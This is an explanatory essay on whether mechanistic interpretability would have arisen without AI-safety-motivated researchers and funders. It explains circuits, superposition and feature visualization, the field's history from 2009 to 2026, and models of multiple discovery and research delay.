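# Whether mechanistic interpretability would exist without safety-motivated researchers and funders

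## What the question means

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Engineers write the procedure by which a network learns, but nobody writes the rules it ends up with, so researchers try to work out what the very large collection of numbers produced by training does. The field got its present name around 2020. Many of its best-known practitioners took it up because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and charities and companies with the same fear have funded it. Neuroscientists and university computer scientists had been studying the insides of networks for other reasons since at least the 1980s. Whether the field would exist without the safety-motivated people and funders is a counterfactual question about how the world would differ if that one cause had been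 missing.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a set of simple units, the neurons. When someone feeds in a picture or a sentence, every neuron outputs a number, its activation. In a typical image network the neuron multiplies each activation *x* from the layer before by a weight *w* (a number that training has fixed), adds up the products and a constant *b*, and outputs zero if the total is negative:

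activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

This arithmetic can produce a car detector, such as the one *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes in InceptionV1, an image classifier with some 10,000 neurons. Neurons in earlier layers respond to wheels and to windows, and the car neuron takes input from both. Wheels raise its activation when they are at the bottom of the patch of image it covers, and windows do so when they are at the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron gives a weight of 1 to "windows at the top" and 1 to "wheels at the bottom", then adds a constant of −1. A photograph of a car might give 0.9 for the windows and 0.8 for the wheels, so the neuron outputs 0.7. A bicycle gives 0.8 for the wheels and nothing for windows, so the total is −0.2 and the neuron outputs zero. It also outputs zero for an upside-down car, because the wheels are at the top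 and the windows at the bottom.

"Wheel", "window" and "car" are features here, meaning properties of the input that the network represents internally. The network may represent a feature with one neuron or with a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. The three features and the weights that connect them form a circuit. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing it. In the invented example, setting the wheel weight to zero stops the photograph of the car from getting through. Olah and colleagues went further with a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1. They set every weight by hand, following the algorithm they believed they had found, and the result closely mimicked the original neurons.

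Many neurons are harder to read. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm as long as the features involved rarely appear together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks in which they could study the effect completely. Neuroscientists were discussing the underlying observation in real neurons in the 1960s, and Geoffrey Hinton was discussing it in artificial ones by the early 1980s, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post on the history of the two terms. The explanation is still disputed. In October 2026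 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V-shaped contour that cat faces and car fronts share, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata's test for a single meaning was too loose.

Saliency maps and probes are older methods that also "look inside" a network, but they differ from circuit work. A saliency map shades the pixels that most affected an output. For a photograph of a car, it might highlight the wheels and windows, which shows where the evidence was in that photograph but not how the network combined it. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. If it can tell from one layer's activations whether the picture contains a car, that layer holds the information, though later layers may never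 use it. Probe results can also be misleading. Without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

Reverse-engineering studies the step that both methods leave out. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compared a trained network to a compiled program whose source code is lost. The weights correspond to instructions and the activations to variables in memory. Nobody can learn a network's behaviour by testing every possible image, but the weights are a finite description of what it does on all of them, if someone can read them. To check an interpretation, researchers often use activation patching, in which they replace an internal activation with one from a different input and see whether the behaviour changes.

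### Four senses of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while at OpenAI, and it first appeared in public in the series of articles that *Zoom In* opened. By his 2024 account, he wanted a name that would get people who had dismissed interpretability to take a second look. Shortly before he left Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, a senior colleague put off by saliency maps had told him that all interpretability was worthless. In that account, his worries about AI had little to do with the choice of name. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) collects his remarks and traces how the word came to mean four different things.

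The term "mechanistic interpretability" has two technical senses and two cultural ones. The narrow technical sense covers research that makes causal claims about how intermediate parts of a network turn input into output. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, including research that uses probes. The narrow cultural sense covers any work from the mechanistic interpretability community, which grew up around AI-safety forums and reading groups. The broad cultural sense covers all research on interpreting AI.

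The answer to the counterfactual question differs with each sense of the term, and in two senses it is uninformative. In the narrow cultural sense, the field could hardly exist without safety motivation by definition, because Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to that community when its lead authors entered through it or through the associated movement for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). In the broad cultural sense, the answer is plainly yes. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database and found that publications on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024, while a search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found 23 in 2024. They warn that the smaller figure misses blog posts, where much of the work appeared, and papers that never use the label.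 Even so, interpretability research as a whole plainly did not depend on the mechanistic community.

The question is more debatable under the technical senses of the term. In the broad sense, describing a network's internals, the work has a long history outside AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of such work with Hinton's 1986 demonstration that a network's units can come to encode interpretable features, and with Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of a network's internal states as it read sentences word by word. Work in the narrow sense, causal explanation, also has roots outside AI safety, but safety-motivated researchers and funders account for a larger share of it, and the size of their contribution is in real doubt. Some researchers would narrow the definition further. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for explanations that are causal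 and falsifiable, and others want a complete causal path from input to output. Requiring a complete path excludes most of the mechanistic community's own early work, so by that standard there was not much of a field early on, even with safety funding.

For a counterfactual, the most useful definition of mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts, whether or not the explanation is complete. This definition falls between the two technical ones, and includes the car circuit but not a probe on its own. Common usage has since broadened. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a forum post for newcomers, records that the term now covers any use of weights or activations to understand a model, and that people call the original programme "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability.

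### Whose motive, and what would exist

"Safety-motivated" can describe a researcher's reasons, an employer's mission or a funder's aim. The three often occur together and are easy to confuse.

Olah's reasons are fairly well documented. He co-authored "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a forum post written while he led a team at OpenAI, describes him as thinking a great deal about how interpretability could help make artificial general intelligence safe. But he began the work at Google Brain, where an advertising company paid his salary. The activation atlas, a map of what a vision network's neurons jointly represent, shows the same mismatch between motive and funder. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* called it "safety-relevant research", but half of the collaboration worked at Google. Anthropic is a clearer case of a safety mission driving the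 work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the founders decided to make interpretability a central part of the company's direction.

Funders' motives can differ from those of the researchers they fund. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, have given millions of dollars in grants for this research, but a student on such a grant may care only about how networks work. Since 2021, a training programme called MATS has also brought in people from outside machine learning.

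"Without safety motivation" can describe more than one scenario. If only the grants were missing, Olah would still have a job at Google. If he weren't worried about AI, he might still continue the work out of curiosity, since curiosity and concern are hard to separate in one person. Removing Anthropic is a larger change because it removes a team, its computers and its access to a leading model.

"Would exist" is also ambiguous. Without safety-motivated researchers and funders, the field might never have developed, or it could have developed later or in another form. Which of these is plausible depends on what "mechanistic interpretability" refers to.

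If "mechanistic interpretability" means the name and the community, it quite likely would never have existed without safety-motivated researchers and funders. One man came up with the name out of irritation at a conversation, and the community formed around arguments about existential risk. But researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, already had a community of their own. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on analysing neural networks in 2018, and two years later their main conference gave the subject its own track. They later quarrelled with the safety-motivated researchers over credit, and without them would presumably have carried on under their own name.

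It is hard to argue that the individual techniques would never have been developed without safety-motivated researchers and funders. Probes, saliency maps and the first uses of activation patching on neural networks came from outside the safety community. The sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned list, builds on decades of work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing. It is unclear how long someone else would have taken to apply these tools to large language models, and whether they would have used them for the same purpose.

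*Curve Detectors*, a later article in the series that began with *Zoom In*, says that if every neuron and connection proved meaningful, this would open a path to reverse-engineering whole networks. Amodei concedes that people have wanted to understand the computations inside networks for about as long as networks have existed, some seventy years, but he considers Olah unusual for seriously trying to understand everything they do. This more ambitious goal has no obvious deadline and seems unlikely to yield many papers quickly, so it is easy to imagine a world in which nobody pursued it for a long time, or one in which scientists pursued it only for a single network, much as biologists map one worm.

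On the last reading, the question is whether the field would have reached a given size by a given year. In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) says that tens of millions of dollars flowed in after the first successes with this method, and describes the disappointment of 2024 and 2025, when the features proved vaguer than they had looked. This reading rules out "never" as an answer, because the field might reach any fixed size eventually, but a delay could still matter. Amodei describes a race in which interpretability has to mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If he is right, a five-year delay could be as bad as the field never beginning, though it would be only a nuisance to a neuroscientist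 who wants to know how networks see.

### The disagreement

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, makes the case for the safety community in *The AI people have been right a lot*, an essay from April 2026. Matthews writes that Olah "more or less founded the field of mechanistic interpretability" and coined its name. The two met at an effective-altruism conference in 2015, and Matthews wrote at the time that the movement's interest in AI risk looked like a wrong turn. Matthews retracts that judgement in the essay. Matthews now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, one of the charities that have funded this research, and so is not a neutral source. The essay is about whose predictions deserve trust, and Matthews does not consider what would have happened without Olah.

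Some readers did ask this question. One replied that AI companies would have had reason to do such work anyway, because customers do not want a black box, and doubted that the safety movement had made much difference to interpretability. Another accepted that some of the movement's achievements might have come about without it, but said that getting them earlier was still worth something. These views are closer than they sound, because the first mostly disputes that the work would never have happened without the movement, while the second defends the claim that it would have happened later.

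Specialists divide along similar lines. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the mechanistic approach new and important in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated, but a direct continuation of existing work once it moved to language. They also credit the mechanistic interpretability community with the field's new popularity. Barez and colleagues count much research from the 1980s and 1990s as part of the field's history, which weakens any claim to have founded it in the 2010s. Matthews is right about the name and has a fair case about the programme of complete reverse-engineering, but claims too much about techniques.

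### Timeline, 2009–2026

- **2009:** Dumitru Erhan and colleagues publish an early form of feature visualization, which uses optimization to make an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron.
- **2014:** Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus show that early layers of the image network AlexNet detect edges and that deeper layers respond to more complex patterns.
- **2015–2017:** Probes become a common tool for studying what language networks represent.
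- **2017:** Olah and colleagues publish "Feature Visualization" in the online journal *Distill*.
- **2018:** Olah starts trying to read off from the weights how neurons work. Language researchers hold the first BlackboxNLP workshop.
- **2020:** *Zoom In* appears on 10 March. Jesse Vig's and Atticus Geiger's groups apply activation patching to neural networks.
- **2021:** Olah, Amodei and others leave OpenAI and start Anthropic. Its researchers turn to language models and give mechanistic interpretability its first explicit definition.
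- **2022:** *Toy Models of Superposition* appears on 14 September.
- **2023:** Anthropic and a separate group of researchers apply sparse autoencoders to small language models.
- **2024:** Anthropic extends the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. The machine-learning conference ICML hosts a workshop on mechanistic interpretability.
- **2025:** Amodei sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027.
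- **2026:** In February investors value Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, at $1.25 billion. In May The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic, while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, translated the model's activations into plain English. Cammarata's essay follows on 15 October; Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate that about 70% of a sample of neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, where in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the model's neurons.

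## How to judge whether a discovery would have been made anyway

Nobody can observe how the past fifteen years of AI research would have gone without the people who worried about AI. Sociologists have long asked whether particular discoveries depended on particular people, and economists have measured what happens to a field when it loses a leading scientist. Their results come mostly from biology and medicine, so they can't settle the case of mechanistic interpretability, but they show which facts about its history would count as evidence.

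### Multiple discovery

When two or more people or groups make the same finding independently, sociologists call it a multiple discovery, or a multiple. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 such cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1923), Ogburn argued that the more inventions already exist, the faster new ones appear, so the stock of inventions grows rather like money at compound interest.

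The sociologist Robert Merton took the idea further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), arguing that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so a discovery with only one finder is the exception that needs explaining. One of his examples, retold in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unknown at his death that other scientists made again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton limited the claim to cases where the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. The second condition is the difficult one for interpretability, because by 2015 plenty of laboratories had trained image networks, but few people were trying to work out from the weights what algorithms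 the networks had learned. If worry about AI supplied much of the attention that followed, Merton's argument doesn't show that the field would have received it otherwise.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, gave the idea a mathematical form in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He used the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when many people each have a small, independent chance of causing it. If the average number of finders per available discovery is μ, the share of discoveries with exactly k finders is

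share(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

An average of one finder per discovery (μ = 1) roughly fitted the 264 multiples that Merton had collected. Discoveries are far from inevitable at that average, because nobody finds 37% of those available, one person finds another 37%, and two or more people find the remaining 26%, which are the multiples. If half the searchers stop searching, μ drops to 0.5 and the share of available discoveries that anyone makes falls from 63% to 39%, a loss of nearly four in ten of the discoveries that would have been made. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later assembled 1,434 multiples and also gave chance a large role in explaining them.

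These fits use lists of multiples, which by definition exclude discoveries with one finder or none, so the 37% is an extrapolation. The curve may also be wrong. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, re-examined Merton's and Simonton's cases, along with protein structures and highly cited papers, and found in each dataset that a few discoveries had far more finders than a Poisson distribution would predict. Some problems may attract more researchers, or finders may influence one another. Li and colleagues still agree with Merton that breakthroughs are inevitable, but they add that funding and infrastructure shape how and when breakthroughs happen, which is most of the dispute about interpretability.

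Many listed multiples were also less independent than they look. Li and colleagues group papers as multiples when later authors cite them in place of the same earlier paper. They count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an independent proposal of the double helix. But James Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Francis Crick finished their model, and the papers came out in the same issue of *Nature*. This is closer to one discovery with shared data than to two independent discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) also counts a single advance as simultaneous breakthroughs when the same authors spread it over several papers, which is not evidence that anyone else would have made it.

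Whether two findings count as the same discovery is partly a matter of choice. *Re-inventing Willis*, a history of rediscovered mathematical models, lists six rediscoveries of the branching process, a model of how a population grows or dies out, in the century after it first appeared in the 1840s. It counts two other closely related models as separate because their mathematics differ, but a reader with a looser standard would count them as another multiple discovery. Interpretability has similar borderline cases, such as the sparse dictionary methods that Anthropic and a separate group both applied to language models in 2023.

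Lists show that multiples happen but not how often, a more basic weakness that the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*. Studies that start from all the work in a field give low figures. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. Structural biologists deposit protein structures in a shared database before publication, so duplicated work leaves a record there even when one team publishes first. More than one team had worked on about 2.9% of the proteins.

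Those averages mostly reflect minor work. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and scientists could see in advance that those proteins mattered. Clancy concludes that someone else would usually have found an idea of obvious importance, but often wouldn't have found the details. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Reverse-engineering an image classifier in 2018 looks like one of these. Once hundreds of millions of people were using language models, it was easier to see why understanding their inner workings mattered.

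### How long the wait would be

Even if a discovery is bound to happen eventually, removing some of the people looking for it can delay it. Suppose that independent groups would reach a result at a total rate of *r* per year. The chance that nobody has reached it after *t* years is e^(−rt), and the average wait is 1/*r*. If one community supplies a share *s* of the rate and then disappears, the rate falls to *r*(1 − *s*), so

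expected wait = 1 / (r(1 − s))

If a discovery has a rate of *r* = 0.5 per year, and the safety-motivated community contributes a share *s* = 0.6 of that rate, the average wait is two years with everyone at work and five years without the community. Both values are invented. The wait without the community is very sensitive to *s*, and rises to 20 years if *s* is 0.9.

The average delay of three years applies before anyone knows which group will reach the result first. Outsiders get there first 40% of the time, and then the community's absence causes no delay. In the other 60% of cases, its absence delays the result by five years on average, which gives the overall average of three (0.6 × 5). So for a result that safety-motivated researchers did reach first, the expected delay in this example is five years. The delay varies widely, with a 37% chance that outsiders still lack the result after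 five years and a 14% chance after ten.

The formula assumes that groups work independently, that the rate stays constant, that outsiders carry on exactly as before, and that the missing people do nothing similar. The last two assumptions are easy to relax. Let *q* be the fraction of the community's work that would go ahead for other reasons, and let *g* multiply the outsiders' rate, above 1 if they do more in the community's absence and below 1 if they do less:

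expected wait = 1 / (r[g(1 − s) + qs])

| What happens without the safety motive | *g* | *q* | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders carry on as before and the missing people do nothing similar | 1 | 0 | 5 years |
| Half of the missing work goes ahead for other reasons | 1 | 0.5 | 2.9 years |
| Outsiders do half as much, for lack of the community's ideas and tools | 0.5 | 0 | 10 years |
| Outsiders do half as much again, because the subject is open | 1.5 | 0 | 3.3 years |

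*q* is higher for a researcher who would have kept going out of curiosity, as Olah might have, and lower for one who came to machine learning only because of a safety training programme.

Dropping the assumption of a constant rate can matter even more. If outsiders would reach a result at a rate of 0.05 per year, the wait averages 20 years. If a commercial boom raises their rate to 0.5 after five years, the average wait drops to six years, because any result still undiscovered when the boom begins takes only two more years on average. A safety community that arrives shortly before such a boom can therefore be first to many results without making any of them happen much sooner.

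Clancy does similar arithmetic with rates closer to the measured ones. If the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2–3% per year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years. At 10% per year, which Clancy offers as a plausible figure for important work, that chance falls to 12%. The example above is generous to outsiders because it assumes a higher rate, 0.2, for them alone.

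### When a leading scientist dies

Economists have measured whether outsiders contribute more or less to a field after it loses its leaders. Leaders' deaths, particularly sudden ones, are closer to an experiment than a comparison of fields with and without star researchers. That comparison would be no use because stars choose promising fields.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. It covered 5,267 pairs of eminent scientist and co-author, and matched each co-author with a similar scientist whose own eminent collaborator had lived. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. Lost connections don't seem to explain the drop, because output fell no more for co-authors of scientists with good links to funding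 bodies. The drop was steeper for co-authors who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's, which the paper attributes to losing an irreplaceable source of ideas.

This suggests a *g* below 1, at least among those near the star. A decade later, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found something different for the field as a whole in a larger study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They looked at 452 deaths, some sudden and some not, and at 3,076 small subfields in which the dead scientists had been active. To define a subfield, they took a paper from the star's last five years and used an algorithm to find the articles closest to it in subject. A 1998 paper on spore formation in yeast, for example, had 72 neighbours. They compared publication in these subfields with publication in similar ones whose stars were still alive.

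After the star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had accounted for only about a tenth of the activity, so total output rose by an estimated 5.2%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The growth came mainly from people who had hardly worked in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream questions but drew on different and more recent literature, rarely built on the star's papers, and produced a disproportionate number of highly cited articles.

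The stars had seldom used control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Only three of the 452 had sat on a panel awarding grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, and the effect was largest where the star had been most eminent.

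The study supports the view that interpretability would have flourished without Olah or Anthropic. University researchers could plausibly have stayed away because they thought a well-funded team had the subject covered. But the newcomers in the study took their subfields in a different direction, so it is stronger evidence that a field would survive than that it would produce the same work. The newcomers' total output also didn't rise, because their extra work in these subfields was offset by less work in others.

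The comparison is seriously limited because these scientists died after helping to build their subfields, at a median age of 61, when the questions, methods and students were already in place. Removing the safety community from the history of interpretability means removing people at the start, and neither study shows that outsiders flock to a subject that nobody has yet made prominent. It also means removing funders, who remain when a scientist dies. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their result to fields that need scarce, expensive equipment, where insiders are likelier to take over, and they leave industrial research as an open question. Both caveats apply to work on the largest language models, which requires a lot of computing power and access to weights that companies mostly keep private.

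### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

If outsiders would not have taken up interpretability on their own, perhaps someone could have paid them to. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. He used NIH calls for proposals on set topics, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each call set aside roughly $2–3 million. Myers compared the topic of each call with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied. He inferred the amount they needed from how they weighed the money on offer against how far the topic was from their earlier work.

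*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for general readers, estimates that getting a scientist to change their work by 30% costs an expected $4 million or so, which is more than any common NIH grant. Changes of that size are ordinary in the data. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that a closely matching topic drew applicants far more strongly than a bigger budget did, and that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

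Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. Winning led them to publish more and to write papers closer to the topic of the call for proposals, but both effects faded after four to five years.

This suggests that a few million dollars would not have been enough to start interpretability by recruiting established professors, and that safety-motivated charities didn't start it that way. Their money probably had more effect on people at the start of their careers, who had no subject to give up. The dollar figures don't transfer well, since a biologist who changes topic may have to re-equip a laboratory and a machine-learning researcher usually doesn't. Myers also found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for their extra cost, so a targeted programme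 isn't necessarily a poor way to start a field.

### Results and research programmes

A research programme is harder to replace than a single result, because someone has to keep choosing the next step. Suppose a programme consists of five results, each of which makes the next one possible, and the same invented rates apply to each step. Removing the community lowers the chance of having the first result within ten years from 99% to 86%, and the chance of having all five from 56% to 5%. A historian who checked only the first result would therefore underestimate the community's effect on the programme.

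The calculation may exaggerate the problem, since anyone who completes one step has a reason to try the next. It may also understate the problem, because it assumes that outsiders would want to go the same way, and separated groups of scientists often don't. Clancy reports that after the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, citations to enemy work fell by 85% as a share of the total, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike with every year of fighting. Mathematics also split during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it. When he was finally able to ask a Soviet mathematician, he learned that people there had done a great deal of work on similar problems.

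Even when researchers make the same discovery independently, the field's later direction can depend on whose version it adopts. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in logic. Church used a system of functions and Turing used an imaginary machine. Li and colleagues remark that the world could have adopted Church's framework instead, and that science would still have advanced. That is true, but students would have learned to picture computation differently.

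### Tests for interpretability

The best evidence that others would have reached a result is that they reached it independently, so it matters when each group published and whether the groups were in contact. A university paper that came out before the corresponding work at OpenAI or Anthropic, or so soon afterwards that the research must have overlapped, is evidence of independent discovery. A paper that cites that work and borrows its methods is evidence of influence, which suggests that outsiders would have done less without the safety community. If nobody duplicated a result after it was published, that proves little, because researchers who could have rediscovered it will usually have read about it and moved on.

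If the networks, computers and mathematics needed for a finding were available for years and nobody produced it, the chance of someone producing it in any given year was probably low. But ten years without the finding before language models became a large business are a poor guide to the years after.

Researchers' careers are more useful than their mission statements for estimating how much of the work would have gone ahead for other reasons. Someone who was already studying how neural networks work internally before worrying about AI might well have continued. The effect of a grant likewise depends on what the recipient would have done without it. A grant to a student who would otherwise have studied physics added a researcher, while a grant to a laboratory already doing the work may only have changed what the work was called.

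Even if researchers without a safety motive had developed every technique, they might not have combined them into a programme to reverse-engineer whole networks. The test for the programme is whether any such group set itself the same goal and kept pursuing it after the first few papers.

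## Feature visualization and circuits at Distill, 2015–2021

Before Anthropic existed, the most determined attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network appeared in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal that Olah helped found. A small group did the work, first at Google and then at OpenAI, mostly on one image classifier, InceptionV1. From 2015 the group made pictures of what individual neurons respond to, as several other laboratories were doing. In 2018 Olah began using such pictures to understand the weights between neurons. Hardly anyone else was attempting that, so his motives matter more for the later work than for the earlier work.

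### Making a picture for a neuron

Training leaves the images alone and adjusts the weights. Feature visualization does the reverse. A researcher starts with an image of random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen neuron's activation, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats. If *I* is the image, *a*(*I*) the neuron's activation and η a small step size, each round is

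I ← I + η · ∂a/∂I

Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues at the University of Montreal published this method, activation maximization, in 2009. The weights of a network's first layer connect directly to pixels, so anyone can display them as small pictures, and Erhan's group wanted something comparable for deeper layers. In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford applied the idea to a large image classifier. They maximized the score *S* that the network gives to a whole class *c*, such as "dalmatian", less a penalty that keeps the pixel values small:

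maximize S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the same year, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus at New York University took another approach. They found the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly, then traced the activation back through the layers to show which parts of each photograph were responsible. They used what they saw to redesign the early layers of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the day, which made it more accurate. None of this work depended on worry about catastrophic AI.

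Photographs show what a neuron responds to in practice, but they don't always show which part of the picture causes the response. A neuron that fires at pictures of clocks may be responding to the clock, its round edge or the wall behind it. An optimized image contains only what raised the activation, so it separates causes from things that happen to accompany them.

In 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google, tried maximizing a whole layer at once and got DeepDream. Its hallucinatory pictures of clouds sprouting dogs spread across the internet that summer. His objective was the sum of the squared activations in the layer. The derivative of *a*² with respect to the image *I* is 2*a* · ∂*a*/∂*I*, so each neuron affects the image in proportion to how active it already is. A patch of cloud that faintly activates a dog detector therefore becomes slightly more dog-like, which activates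 the detector more, and the cycle repeats.

Olah said in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the effective-altruism movement, that he heard Mordvintsev give a talk about the early results and dropped everything else to join in (*Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*). When he applied the technique to single classes, the images for "barbell" included an arm holding it. Psychologists wrote to ask about the images' resemblance to drug experiences. Olah thought the attention did little for the research, because the group didn't yet understand what it had found.

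### What "Feature Visualization" added

Without constraints, the optimization mostly produces fine, meaningless ripples that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. Most of the research after 2009 tried to suppress them. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) groups the methods into three families. The first penalizes fine detail, for instance differences between neighbouring pixels, which also blurs real edges. The second shifts or rotates the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after the movement can build up. The third uses a second network to generate the image, which gives the most lifelike results but makes it unclear which network a detail came from.

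The article also set out what a researcher can choose to maximize. In an image network the same detector repeats at every position, and the full set of copies is a channel. With *a*[x, y, z] for the activation of channel z at position (x, y), the choices are:

| What to visualize | Quantity to increase |
|---|---|
| One neuron at one position | a[x, y, z] |
| One channel | Σ a[x, y, z] over all positions |
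| A whole layer (DeepDream) | Σ a[x, y, z]² over all positions and channels |
| A class, by its raw score | score[k] |
| A class, by its probability | softmax(score)[k] |

Softmax turns raw scores into probabilities, so the probability of one class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. In an invented example, an image that scores 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat" has a 73% probability of "dog". Lowering the cat score to −2 raises that to 98% without making the image any more like a dog. The group got better pictures by optimizing raw scores, though it suspected that this might simply be because softmax is harder to optimize through.

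Its main technical advance was to have the optimizer adjust the strengths of waves of different widths that add up to the image, instead of adjusting pixels directly. The method scaled the waves so that fine ripples no longer had an advantage, and it treated colours similarly. Each published picture took 2,560 steps. At every step the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it again.

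The other addition dealt with the fact that optimization usually gives one extreme example. The group made several images at once and rewarded them for differing. For each image it computed a table *G*, whose entry for channels p and q is

G[p, q] = Σ a[x, y, p] · a[x, y, q], summed over all positions

This records which channels are active together, regardless of where, and so it summarizes the image's textures. The cosine of the angle between two such tables is close to 1 when the textures are alike. With *f* for the chosen quantity from the table of objectives and *T* for the random shifts and rotations, the whole objective is roughly

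maximize Σᵢ f(T(Iᵢ)) − λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(Gᵢ, Gⱼ)

The extra term could change how a neuron was interpreted. One neuron's single optimized image showed two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The varied set included an image with no eyes and another with upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur. Photographs, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur, broadly confirmed this. However, the term can also add irrelevant features, such as stray eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

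Most of this would probably have appeared without Olah. *Feature Visualization* lists ten earlier works on the method, four of them from 2015. Two of those, one by Vedaldi and Aravindh Mahendran and the other by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, went to the same computer-vision conference, whose deadline fell months before DeepDream became public. Those groups were working independently. Audun Øygard's pictures, also from 2015, used the random shifts that Mordvintsev had introduced, so they are evidence of his influence. Even within the *Distill* team, Mordvintsev wrote the original code, proposed the diversity term and discovered that reducing fine ripples had a dramatic effect. Olah explained why it worked, refined the method and wrote most of the text.

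Olah's explanations and software may have mattered more than his being first. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced Lucid in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Lucid was a free library that grew out of the DeepDream code, and it came with notebooks that let anyone reproduce the pictures in a browser. Someone who would have needed weeks to get usable images could now begin in an afternoon. This easier start raises the outsiders' rate in the delay formula, so removing Olah would lower it.

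### From pictures to weights

A weight in the middle of a network is uninformative until someone knows what the neurons it connects respond to. In the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared feature visualizations to variable names in a computer program. In InceptionV1, a neuron that responds to dogs' heads facing right feeds another that responds to a head with a neck. The connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Knowing what both neurons respond to explains why the large positive weights are on the side where the head should be.

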